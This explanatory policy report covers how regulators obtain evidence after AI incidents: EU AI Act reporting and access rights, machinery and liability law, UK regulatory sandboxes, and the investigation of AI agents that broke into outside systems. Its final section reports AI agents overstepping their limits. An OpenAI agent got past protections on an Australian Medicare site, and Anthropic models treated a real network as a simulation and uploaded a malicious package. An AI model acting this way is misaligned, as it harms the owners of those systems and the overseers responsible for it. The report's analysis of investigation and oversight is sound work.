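Britain's new vehicle inspectors will be able to demand almost any evidence, but only about vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers many more products. It gives national market surveillance authorities specific rights to the records, training data and, in some cases, source code of AI systems it classes as high-risk. But most of the rules behind these rights will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, and in July 2026 the EU moved industrial machinery to a separate law.

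An AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside safety assessment under a law listed in the Act's Annex I, such as the laws on lifts and medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, such as recruiting staff, allocating work or controlling gas supplies. Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as an employer.

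### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident, as the law firm CMS summarises the definition, is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- death or serious injury;
- serious damage to property or the environment;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

The provider must report the incident to the authority in the country where it happened, as soon as it establishes that its system was, or was reasonably likely to have been, a cause. The current reporting rule, the European Commission's *Article 73*, sets a limit of 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a breach that harms people in several countries. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete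 report first.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must also report it, immediately telling the provider and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it must follow the provider's reporting rules itself. This gives the authority a second source if the provider wrongly decides its software played no part and so doesn't report the incident.

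After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. If its investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, it must tell the authorities first. A rule like this might have saved the speed-limit database at Machynlleth, which a technician deleted on the supplier's advice. But the provider doesn't have to wait for permission. The rule also covers only the provider's investigations, so it might not stop a customer from resetting a machine to get back to work, or a routine update from replacing the software.

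The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. These may include a recall, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A week is long enough to stop sales or warn other users, but rarely long enough to find out why a learned model failed, so the authority will often have to rely on the provider's account at first.

The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. It published a draft eight weeks late (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until November. One practical rule in the draft, according to the law firm Freshfields, is that the provider should use the deployer's business location if nobody knows exactly where an incident happened.

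### What an authority can ask to see

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Providers of other systems have to work out which events are relevant. Unless technical standards are more specific, an investigator could find the same kind of gap as in the Ford crashes.

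Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, and deployers have the same duty. That is long enough if someone reports an accident promptly, but it may be too short to preserve records of earlier near misses, which could show that the company had been warned.

An authority can obtain a system's logs, and the documents showing that the system meets the rules, by making a reasoned request (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*). The European Commission's *Article 74* adds full access to documentation and to the data the provider used to train, tune and test the system, as far as the authority needs them for its work. The provider may have to give the authority's staff remote access, with security safeguards. The NTSB appears to have had less access in Tempe. With Uber's training data,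 investigators could have counted the examples showing people pushing bicycles at night.

Source code is harder to get. The authority must explain its request and meet both of these conditions:

- it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems;
- it has exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or they have proved insufficient.

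To demand source code, an authority would have to connect the accident to a legal requirement, such as the requirement that a system be sufficiently accurate and robust, because wanting to know what caused the accident is not enough by itself. The authority should usually be able to do so after a serious injury, but it would still have to try other methods first.

For a machine-learning system, the code may be less useful than the training data or the model's weights. Article 74 does not mention weights. Authorities' general power to demand embedded software could cover weights stored in a product, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that runs on the provider's server.

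A provider that has built its system on another company's general-purpose model may be unable to supply details about that model. Under *Article 75*, a national authority that has tried and failed to get them can ask the Commission's AI Office, which must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

The AI Office also directly supervises some AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, but not AI in Annex I products. For the systems it supervises, it can order a company to keep data and explain its system, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Articles 73 and 74 do not give national authorities a similar power to order companies to keep evidence, although national law may.

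### When the rules start

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The main reasons the EU gave for the delay were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

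Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply yet, so providers probably have no reporting duty until December 2027. Article 74's access rights are probably delayed for the same reason.

Many systems will remain outside the Act even after these dates. If a provider has sold at least one unit of a model before the rules start, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

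The Act also leaves most of the machines in this reference's cases to other laws. Products in Section B of Annex I are exempt from nearly all of the Act, including Articles 73 and 74. That section already covered cars, trains and aircraft, and the July amendment moved machinery there too. Medical devices are still in Section A, but their providers use the Act's reporting system only for breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own rules for reporting injuries.

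### A separate law for machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Unlike the directive, it requires machines to be able to keep, for five years, a record of interventions in their safety software and of each version installed after the machine goes on sale. An investigator could use this record to find out which version was running at the time of an accident, unless someone had bypassed the logging.

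Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also record their safety software's decisions and keep these records for a year. The Regulation does not define the term clearly, so a manufacturer might argue that a model does not evolve if its weights stay fixed after training. If a court agreed, the rule would not cover many learned vision systems.

An authority can obtain the source code or programming logic of safety software on a reasoned request if it needs them to check the safety requirements. The AI Act would require it to exhaust other tests first, but the Regulation does not. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensors, the manufacturer's file must describe the training data and how the company tested the system, but the Regulation does not expressly require the manufacturer to hand over the data. An authority could try to obtain the data under its general powers.

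The July amendment requires the Commission to add safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide to the amendment, says "The protection is not dropped, it is relocated." That is broadly true of the manufacturer's duties, but the list of provisions to carry over omits Article 74, so the express right to training data may be lost. It also omits Article 26, which requires employers to report incidents and keep logs.

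The machinery rules will also affect Northern Ireland. The British government notes in a memorandum to the Northern Ireland Assembly that the Machinery Regulation is among the EU laws covered by the Windsor Framework, the agreement on trade in Northern Ireland (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

### Evidence through the courts

An injured person has no right to use an authority's powers, but may be able to get evidence by suing the manufacturer. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

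A claimant must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume the product was defective, although the manufacturer can still try to prove otherwise.

The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. An authority's findings could therefore help an injured person, even though the authority did not investigate on their behalf. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may only need to show that a defect was likely.

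| | AI Act | Machinery Regulation | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand evidence | Market surveillance authority | Market surveillance authority | Injured person, through a court |
| Records of how the system behaved | Kept for at least six months | Safety decisions kept for one year, software versions for five | Relevant records the manufacturer still has |
| Training data | Full access where necessary | Description only | If the court finds disclosure necessary and proportionate |
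| Source code | After other checks have failed | If necessary to check safety | If the court finds disclosure necessary and proportionate |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2027 | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The presumption gives companies a good reason to cooperate, but it is used to decide who pays, not to find the cause. A manufacturer might compensate one person rather than disclose how its model works. Other owners of the same machine would then learn nothing, and they might also learn nothing if the company settled early. The disclosure rule also cannot recover data that nobody recorded, although a manufacturer that failed to build in legally required logging could face the presumption for breaking a safety rule.

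### An injury at a sorting plant

Suppose a recycling company buys a new robot in March 2027. Its camera and learned vision system find plastic bottles on a conveyor belt, and an arm picks them up. That October, a worker reaches in to clear a jam, and the arm crushes her hand.

If the plant relied on a fence to protect her by stopping the robot whenever someone opened it, the vision system was only sorting bottles. Under the AI Act's amended definition, software used solely for efficiency or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Investigators would then mainly need to find out why the fence had not protected her, which is ordinary inspection work.

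If the vision system was also meant to detect people and stop the arm, its failure could have caused the injury. The people involved would then have these duties and rights:

| Who | What they must do or can ask for | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Report the injury under national workplace law | The national deadline, such as three days in Germany |
| Manufacturer | Tell the market surveillance authority if it has reason to believe that the robot breaks the safety rules and endangers people | Immediately |
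| Workplace inspectors | Examine the site and question staff, under national law | No common EU deadline |
| Market surveillance authority | Request technical documents, software records and source code; buy and test another robot | Within a year for recorded safety decisions, or five years for software versions |
| Worker | Sue the manufacturer and ask the court to order disclosure | Generally within three years of learning of the injury, the defect and who is liable |

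No AI Act deadline would apply, because the accident happened before August 2028 and involved machinery. The manufacturer could investigate for several weeks before deciding that its robot was unsafe. The authority might hear about the injury sooner from workplace inspectors, but only if the two bodies shared reports.

The worker would have three years to sue, but the robot might keep records of its safety decisions for only one year. The records might also be on a computer at the plant, in which case the manufacturer would not have them to disclose. Soon after the accident, her lawyer would need to ask both companies to preserve the records.

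If the same accident happened on 2 October 2028 with a newly built robot, the Commission's additions to the machinery rules should be in force. If those additions set the same reporting deadlines as the AI Act, the manufacturer would have to report by 17 October. The authority would still have to rely on its general powers to obtain training data, unless the additions also covered access to it.

The result would be different if the worker had been hurt because software that assigned tasks according to each person's working speed had given her too little time to clear jams safely. This software would be high-risk under Annex III, so from December 2027 the authority would have an express right to its training data. Oddly, the law gives an authority a clearer right to the data used to train task-assignment software than to the data used to train a robot to recognise people.

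### Do the access rights endanger trade secrets?

Companies have legitimate reasons to worry about disclosure, since a training data set can be expensive to assemble and a competitor could benefit from a leak. But the AI Act requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential, and it allows remote access so that the data can stay on the provider's computers. Logs of a single accident also reveal much less about a product than its source code does.

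Before an authority can request source code, it must show that tests, data and documents were not enough, and it needs technical staff to do this convincingly. A well-staffed authority could meet this condition within weeks, but a small one might never meet it. The Machinery Regulation has a better rule, because it limits requests to what the authority needs without requiring it to try everything else first.

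Confidentiality can prevent outsiders from checking an official finding, as it did with NASA's review of Toyota's code. Although Article 74 does not require it, European authorities could reduce this problem by publishing their test methods and results and withholding only the code and data.

### Overlapping authorities and missing staff

Several public bodies could investigate the sorting robot. Workplace inspectors would look at the employer, a market surveillance authority at the product, and a data protection authority at the camera if it recorded workers. After a death, the police might also investigate. The EU moved machinery to a separate law partly to reduce such overlap, so that manufacturers would not have to satisfy two sets of AI rules.

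For products still in Section A, the AI Act normally leaves supervision to the authority that already handles the product. This is sensible because staff who know lifts are better placed to judge a lift accident than a new AI agency. But it spreads the work across many bodies. Ireland has designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, and the Netherlands has proposed ten. Each may need AI expertise, even if it handles only one serious case in several years. Cyprus has instead given all of this supervision to its Commissioner of Communications, who can concentrate the expertise but will have to ask others about the products.

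Referring a case to the AI Office could also cause delay. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company that the office supervises, it can ask the office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. By then, four months of the six-month minimum period for keeping logs would have passed, so the office would need to order the company early on to preserve them.

Member states were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, reported that as of 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 had designated both kinds they needed, one for market surveillance and one to approve the bodies that assess products. Twelve had made partial progress, such as publishing a draft law. The other six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated none. Germany's draft law would give the work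 to its Federal Network Agency but still needed parliament's approval. Spain counted as partial even though it had set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023.

Article 70 of the AI Act requires "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available" whose expertise includes "an in-depth understanding of AI technologies", as well as of data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. One person is unlikely to know all of this, so the rule implies a small team. The words "permanently available" suggest that a country cannot comply just by hiring a consultant after each accident, although several authorities might be able to share a team.

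The Act does not specify how many staff are sufficient. Governments must review their needs every year and, starting in August 2025, report to the Commission every two years on whether resources are adequate. Article 70 does not require anyone to publish these reports, and the Future of Life Institute's country-by-country overview lists authorities without giving staff numbers. These sources therefore don't show how many people in the authorities could examine a model.

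The Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts that can advise member states, and the July amendment simplified the fees. But as with NHTSA in 2004, someone on the authority's own staff would have to recognise that a case needed an expert. By June, only the nine countries with both authorities in place had clearly settled which bodies would handle such cases. The rest have until December 2027, when the first incident reports fall due.

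## Regulatory sandboxes: whether supervised trials teach inspectors what they need

Before the first incident reports arrive, European authorities need staff who can examine an AI system. They could train some of them in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator and firms test a product or rule together for a limited time. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. Two British safety regulators, one in construction and one in medical devices, have since tried it with AI. The medical regulator published useful findings about how AI products fail, but neither regulator appears to have used its sandbox to practise investigating an accident.

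### HSE's construction sandbox

In 2023 HSE ran the Industrial Safetytech Regulatory Sandbox with Safetytech Accelerator, a non-profit organisation. HSE's *Building the world's first Industrial Safetytech Regulatory Sandbox* (2023) describes an eight-month project with a grant from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund. The trial itself was due to run for three months from April, according to Construction Management's *HSE accelerator targets safety technology innovators*. KHL's *Six startups selected for first regulatory sandbox for industrial safetytech* reports that six start-ups joined seven large companies, including Balfour Beatty, Costain and Heathrow Airport.

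HSE listed five of the start-ups as presenters of results in London that October. FYLD turns site video into risk assessments. HAL Robotics makes software for programming robots. Plinx uses wireless sensors to keep people out of hazardous areas, Eave makes ear defenders that record noise, and Machine Eye uses deep learning to detect people near machinery.

Machine Eye's product was probably the most relevant to an investigator. An inspector who had watched its trial might know whether it misses people in dust, in darkness or when they crouch, and whether it stores its images. HSE's announcements describe what the five products do but not how they failed or what records they kept.

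Balmforth (2023), who led the project for HSE, wrote in *Executive comment* that the start-ups would write feasibility studies, which HSE and the construction companies would help shape. Construction Management reported that the studies would appear in a final report to the government's Better Regulation Executive that autumn, but no copy is easy to find online. HSE says the sandbox was meant to explore practical barriers to adopting the technology, so participants may have spent little time on failures. The HSE staff named in the event's programme were scientists and data specialists, not inspectors.

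HSE's next sandbox had even less to do with accident investigation. Five technology companies spent six months developing products that use regulatory information to help construction firms comply, according to KHL's *Sandbox aims to shape future of smarter health and safety*.

### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, has published much more about its sandbox, the AI Airlock. The pilot ran from spring 2024 to March 2025. It attracted 40 applications, and four of the five chosen products completed it (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report*, 2025). A second phase, which ended in March 2026, took seven products from 51 applications (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026).

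The Airlock used three kinds of test. Experts discussed a product in a workshop, developers tested it on a computer, or a hospital ran it in a realistic setting without affecting anyone's care. Workshops were the only kind of test used for four of the seven products in phase 2.

| Phase | Product | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Philips AutoImpression, which summarises radiology reports | Can developers test it on artificial reports? | A language model graded poor human writing inconsistently |
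| Pilot | SmartGuideline, which answers questions from clinical guidelines | Does looking up the guidelines prevent invented answers? | None in 436 questions, against 23 from a basic model |
| Pilot | OncoFlow, which suggests cancer treatments | How should it explain its suggestions? | Most clinicians wanted detailed explanations |
| Pilot | FAMOS, which monitors other AI products | Can it reveal problems in use? | Staff at one hospital site agreed with the AI more often over time |
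| 2 | TORTUS, which writes notes of consultations | When does note-taking become medical advice? | Many notes went beyond the product's purpose |
| 2 | Nu and Aegis, which support weight loss | When does a wellness product become a medical device? | Several low-risk features together can change its function |
| 2 | Safe Summarisation, which writes hospital discharge summaries | How should developers control updates? | Monitoring results can decide whether an update goes ahead |
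| 2 | Eye2Gene, which detects genetic eye disease | How can developers monitor it with few patients? | A statistical change may not matter clinically |
| 2 | DeepX AI, which assesses skin lesions | Does it work equally well on all skin tones? | Good overall results can hide poor results for one group |
| 2 | PANProfiler Colorectal, which analyses tissue slides | How should developers measure accuracy? | The usual measures may not suit an imperfect comparison test |
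| 2 | Octopath, which looks for cancer on tissue slides | How should developers manage changes in performance? | It detected about 91% of cases, but this varied from week to week |

### What an investigator could use

The TORTUS trial shows why an investigator reviewing a developer's test results should ask what conditions a safeguard was tested under, as well as whether it passed. The product had one safeguard to remove hallucinations (false statements that a language model makes up) and another to block attempts to manipulate the system. Both worked in offline tests. In realistic use, the hallucination filter still worked, but the manipulation safeguard had no significant effect because users were not trying to manipulate the system.

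In realistic use, about 39% of TORTUS's notes contained material outside its intended purpose with the safeguards off, and 20% with them on. A company could truthfully describe its product as a note-taker while the product was giving something close to medical advice. Inspectors would find this by comparing a sample of the product's output with its stated purpose, without examining the model.

The pilot also gave examples of useful records. OncoFlow logged its recommendations, users' interactions with it and the source documents, each with a unique identifier. With those logs, an investigator could check whether a bad suggestion followed from conflicting documents, which sometimes made the software's output unclear. Safe Summarisation's plan for updates required a person to approve changes to its instructions, reference data or underlying model. Those approvals would help investigators establish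 what had changed before an accident. But developers told MHRA that a model rented from another company can change in ways that are hard to tie to a particular update.

FAMOS came closest to detecting errors after deployment. Its dashboard tracks the quality of an AI product's input data, the product's results, and how often staff agree with them. Newton's Tree, its developer, tried it with chest X-ray software in Leeds and Glasgow. Agreement stayed fairly stable in Leeds but rose in Glasgow, which could mean that staff there had stopped checking the software carefully. Such automation complacency contributed to the Uber crash in Tempe.

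The evidence is too weak to support the statement in MHRA's summary that the trial identified over-reliance in Glasgow. Each site had only four readers. All four in Glasgow were trainees, some working at night, while three of the four in Leeds had more than ten years' experience and all four worked office hours. One unusual reader could have produced much of the trend, and the published analysis was interim. The trial did show that a dashboard can reveal a pattern worth investigating, but nobody had established how large a change should trigger action, and workshop participants were unsure who should respond to a warning.

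An investigator would also need more than the dashboard, because it would show MHRA only trends combined across products and hospitals. The hospital could examine individual records, so MHRA would have to ask the hospital to find out whether one tired doctor had accepted a wrong result.

### How much MHRA's staff learned first-hand

MHRA's staff helped plan the tests but did not run them. In the pilot, they did not review the products' technical files or obtain the test data. In phase 2, the developers did all the practical testing and analysis, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. The agency's staff therefore learned mostly from the developers' accounts, much as the NTSB learned about Uber's model from Uber.

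They could still find weaknesses in those accounts. MHRA reported that Philips had based its tests on medical records that had also been used to train the language model. A model may do well on data it was trained on, so an investigator should ask whether any impressive test result came from such data.

The independent evaluators mainly asked participants about their experience. For the pilot, University of Nottingham researchers interviewed 25 people, attended meetings and examined documents. In phase 2, the research agency Woodnewton found evidence that MHRA had built its skills, but the published summary includes no measure of what staff could do afterwards. Participants also asked for more technical AI expertise within the programme and clearer guidance from it.

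The MHRA has turned its findings into recommendations on monitoring, updates and incident reporting. These are mostly about how to regulate products, and the published reports don't show whether anyone who investigates device incidents has used them.

### No rehearsed investigation

MHRA's "simulation workshops" were round-table discussions of scenarios, and its reports do not describe an exercise in which staff investigated an incident. HSE's announcements do not mention one either.

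The Airlock would have been a good place to test whether an investigator could explain an error from the records. The MHRA could have chosen one incorrect TORTUS note and asked an investigator to work out what the clinician had said, which version of the software was running, and whether anyone had edited the note. The developer could have withheld its own explanation until the investigator had attempted one. If the logs were inadequate, the developer could have improved them before a patient was harmed.

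### The European Union's requirement

The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or take part in a joint one. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) reports that in June the EU postponed it to 2 August 2027.

Countries have been slow to set up sandboxes. In August 2025 only Spain had one running, according to a count by Deirdre Ahern that Marcelin cites. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced plans. These figures cover only 26 of the 27 member states. Shaping Tomorrow was still citing them in July 2026, but they may understate recent progress. Spain's sandbox took 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the Spanish authority used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act.

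Companies join sandboxes voluntarily. Those that follow the agreed plan in good faith face no administrative fines but remain liable for any harm they cause. Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that this protection is too little in return for close official scrutiny. Marcelin, by contrast, worries that companies may choose whichever country has the least demanding sandbox. The recent amendments also created an EU-level sandbox under the AI Office, with priority for smaller companies.

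The sandboxes will be most useful for accident investigation if the staff who supervise them also handle incidents. A country could meet the deadline with a sandbox in which staff only advise start-ups on paperwork.

### Britain's proposed AI Growth Lab

The British government wants to go further and suspend some rules during trials. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a consultation by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, proposed temporary exemptions for AI products, with supervisors able to end a trial at any time. Either the government or a lead regulator would run each trial. The department said the Lab would bring "deep AI expertise to supervision" and help regulators that lack skills. This is still a hope, and the department's figures cover investment and faster product launches, not what regulators learn.

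The Lab is so far only advisory. In June 2026 the government chose legal services as the first sector, and *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026) states that existing legal requirements will stay the same. The power to suspend rules would come from a planned Regulating for Growth Bill, according to the government's guidance *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026).

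The department intends to protect safety provisions and workers' rights from any exemption. But it also suggests a radiology trial that would modify the legal requirement for a registered professional to take responsibility for interpreting a scan, so that AI could work alone. This requirement is part of a law meant to protect patients from unnecessary radiation, so Parliament would need to define "safety provisions" carefully.

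### Criticisms and replies

Sandboxes work with a few volunteer companies. The Airlock has had 11 products in two phases, and the pilot favoured applicants with data and test facilities ready. Companies with poor records or something to hide are less likely to apply, but investigators may well encounter them later. This matters less if a sandbox is meant to uncover unfamiliar problems rather than estimate how common they are. A single trial showed that TORTUS's safeguard behaved differently in realistic use.

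Small trials are a poor basis for relaxing a safety rule. SmartGuideline's 436 answers contained no fabrications, but by a standard statistical calculation its true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. At that rate, a service answering 10,000 questions a day would give nearly 70 fabricated answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resembled those that doctors would ask. Supporters of the Growth Lab can reply that supervised use would produce more evidence than laboratory tests, and that officials could stop a trial early. This is a reasonable answer for frequent errors that staff can correct, but a short trial could easily miss a rare, fatal error.

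Working closely with a company may also make officials reluctant to criticise it. The Nottingham evaluators recognised a tension between guiding developers and staying independent. One participant said the Airlock team and its expert committee acted as a "firewall" between the companies and other regulatory staff. MHRA states that selection for the Airlock is not regulatory approval. If a sandbox product later harms someone, the officials who helped plan its tests should brief the investigators but not lead the investigation.

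Knowledge can disappear when staff move on, particularly after short projects such as HSE's, which lasted eight months. MHRA has reduced this risk by publishing detailed reports and securing three years of funding for the Airlock from April 2026. Reports preserve findings but cannot replace someone who has practised reading a product's logs.

### Other ways to build the skills

The published evaluations of the Airlock do not compare it with other kinds of training, so any ranking of these options has to be based on what investigators lacked in past cases.

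A secondment, in which a regulator temporarily lends an employee to another organisation, would give that person longer practical experience than a series of workshops. If NHTSA had placed an engineer with NASA's team during the Toyota inquiry, the agency would have kept some of what the team learned. A secondment to a manufacturer would teach more about its products, but the employee would have to stay out of cases involving that company and might decide not to come back.

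Joint exercises are cheaper than sandboxes and better suited to practising the first hours after an accident. Railway staff, the supplier and investigators could have rehearsed a signalling failure at Machynlleth and discovered that nobody had told technicians which files to save. An exercise would show investigators whom to call and which records are lost first, though it would not teach them how a model works.

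A shared laboratory would let investigators run tests themselves. In the Cambrian case, the supplier had the only replica of the signalling system, and the NTSB had to test BlueCruise's camera at a Ford facility. Several regulators could share the cost of equipment and specialists, although they would still need companies to provide their software. MHRA already works with two research centres that bring together universities, companies and regulators. HSE discusses AI with other regulators in two forums, which may help them agree on standards, but inspectors would still need practice.

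Joint exercises are the best place to start for a regulator with little money. MHRA could add one to the Airlock's third phase at modest cost, because the developers, hospitals and experts will already be working together.

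## AI agents that broke into outside systems: incidents with no established investigator

MHRA and HSE ran their sandboxes for products they already regulated. No public body was clearly responsible for investigating when an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into a government website in Australia in June 2026. Anthropic, a rival developer, then disclosed that its own models had also broken into outside systems. Each company had most of the evidence about what its own AI had done, and each investigated itself before any official did.

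### The Medicare breach

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the fullest public timeline, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got past the protections on a site that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

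| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare statistics site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the site has a security flaw | 88 |
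| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The government has made the breach public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", then took four weeks to report it. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia's staff checked once a day. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government added nine days by failing to pass the news upwards. A lack of technical skill does not explain either delay. Services Australia's staff took only four days to confirm the flaw after reading the email.

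The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the agent obtained no personal details, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post relaying Guardian reporting. The agent also accessed three other systems, according to the same post. Services Australia could check OpenAI's account of the Medicare site against its own server logs if it had kept them for three months.

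### Who investigated, and with what powers

Services Australia's cybersecurity staff did the first technical work. Albanese ordered a forensic investigation and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of his "extreme concern", according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). He also commissioned a rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). The National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the cyber intelligence agency), the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia took part.

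The review was mainly about the government's own arrangements. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* cover whether Australia had suitable rules for reporting AI incidents, sharing information between agencies and punishing offenders, but not why the agent had broken in. They describe its behaviour as "mis-aligned", meaning that it departed from what its developer intended, but cite OpenAI's report as the source of their information. They mention no power to make OpenAI produce evidence, so the reviewers presumably depended on what OpenAI had offered to provide.

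The reviewers were not fully independent of the government's response either, because Services Australia helped review events that included its own delay. The government has published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. Albanese suggested it withheld them for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

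Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 provides for a more independent inquiry by a Cyber Incident Review Board, which can conduct no-fault reviews of serious cyber incidents and require organisations to hand over documents. PM&C's terms of reference do not mention the board. Even the board might have struggled to enforce a demand for documents against a company whose staff and servers are mostly abroad.

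A criminal investigation could have brought stronger powers, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported in September that the authorities might pursue one. According to Bot Mutiny, it was clear by November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether this was because the company had broken no law. Computer-crime offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, which is hard to prove if nobody told the agent to break in.

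### What Australia plans to do

The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations. The headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation is only that the government "consider" it. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. A new regulator would be able to penalise companies that do not report incidents rapidly or allow independent checks of their models, and the AI Safety Institute would carry out those checks.

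Two of the recommendations may conflict. One is that the government explore legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses. The suggested model is Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies can do with information that companies give them about a cyber incident. The other is that officials consider a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. A company that feared prosecution would report as little as possible unless the protection was strong. The NTSB and Britain's planned vehicle inspectors deal with a similar problem by keeping investigation separate from punishment.

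Bot Mutiny lists six duties that the government may impose on AI companies, including security controls, risk management and rapid notification. None expressly requires a company to preserve evidence after an incident or give its logs to an investigator. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set capability requirements for people who investigate serious AI incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked where those people were in the plan.

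### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

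*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. It does not cover another incident, which British government testers reported.

This disclosure is more useful than OpenAI's first email to Services Australia because it addresses why the models acted as they did. It is also credible where it goes against Anthropic's interests, just as Exponent's report was credible when it blamed the software and map of its client, Cruise. But the finding about concealment is one Anthropic would prefer, and checking it would require the models' records.

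The configuration mistake is the easiest part to investigate. An inspector could ask who set up the test network, who checked that it was isolated, and why nobody noticed the outside traffic. These questions require some knowledge of networks but none of machine learning. Investigators exposed Uber's weak supervision in Tempe by asking similar ones.

### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adapts methods for investigating human error in aviation and other industries. It divides the causes of an agent's failure into three groups.

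- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data, the feedback it received, its standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular job. The task may be vague, the agent may have more access than it needs, or a web page may contain text planted to mislead it.
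- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in noticing information, understanding it, choosing what to do, or doing it. The label describes behaviour and does not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

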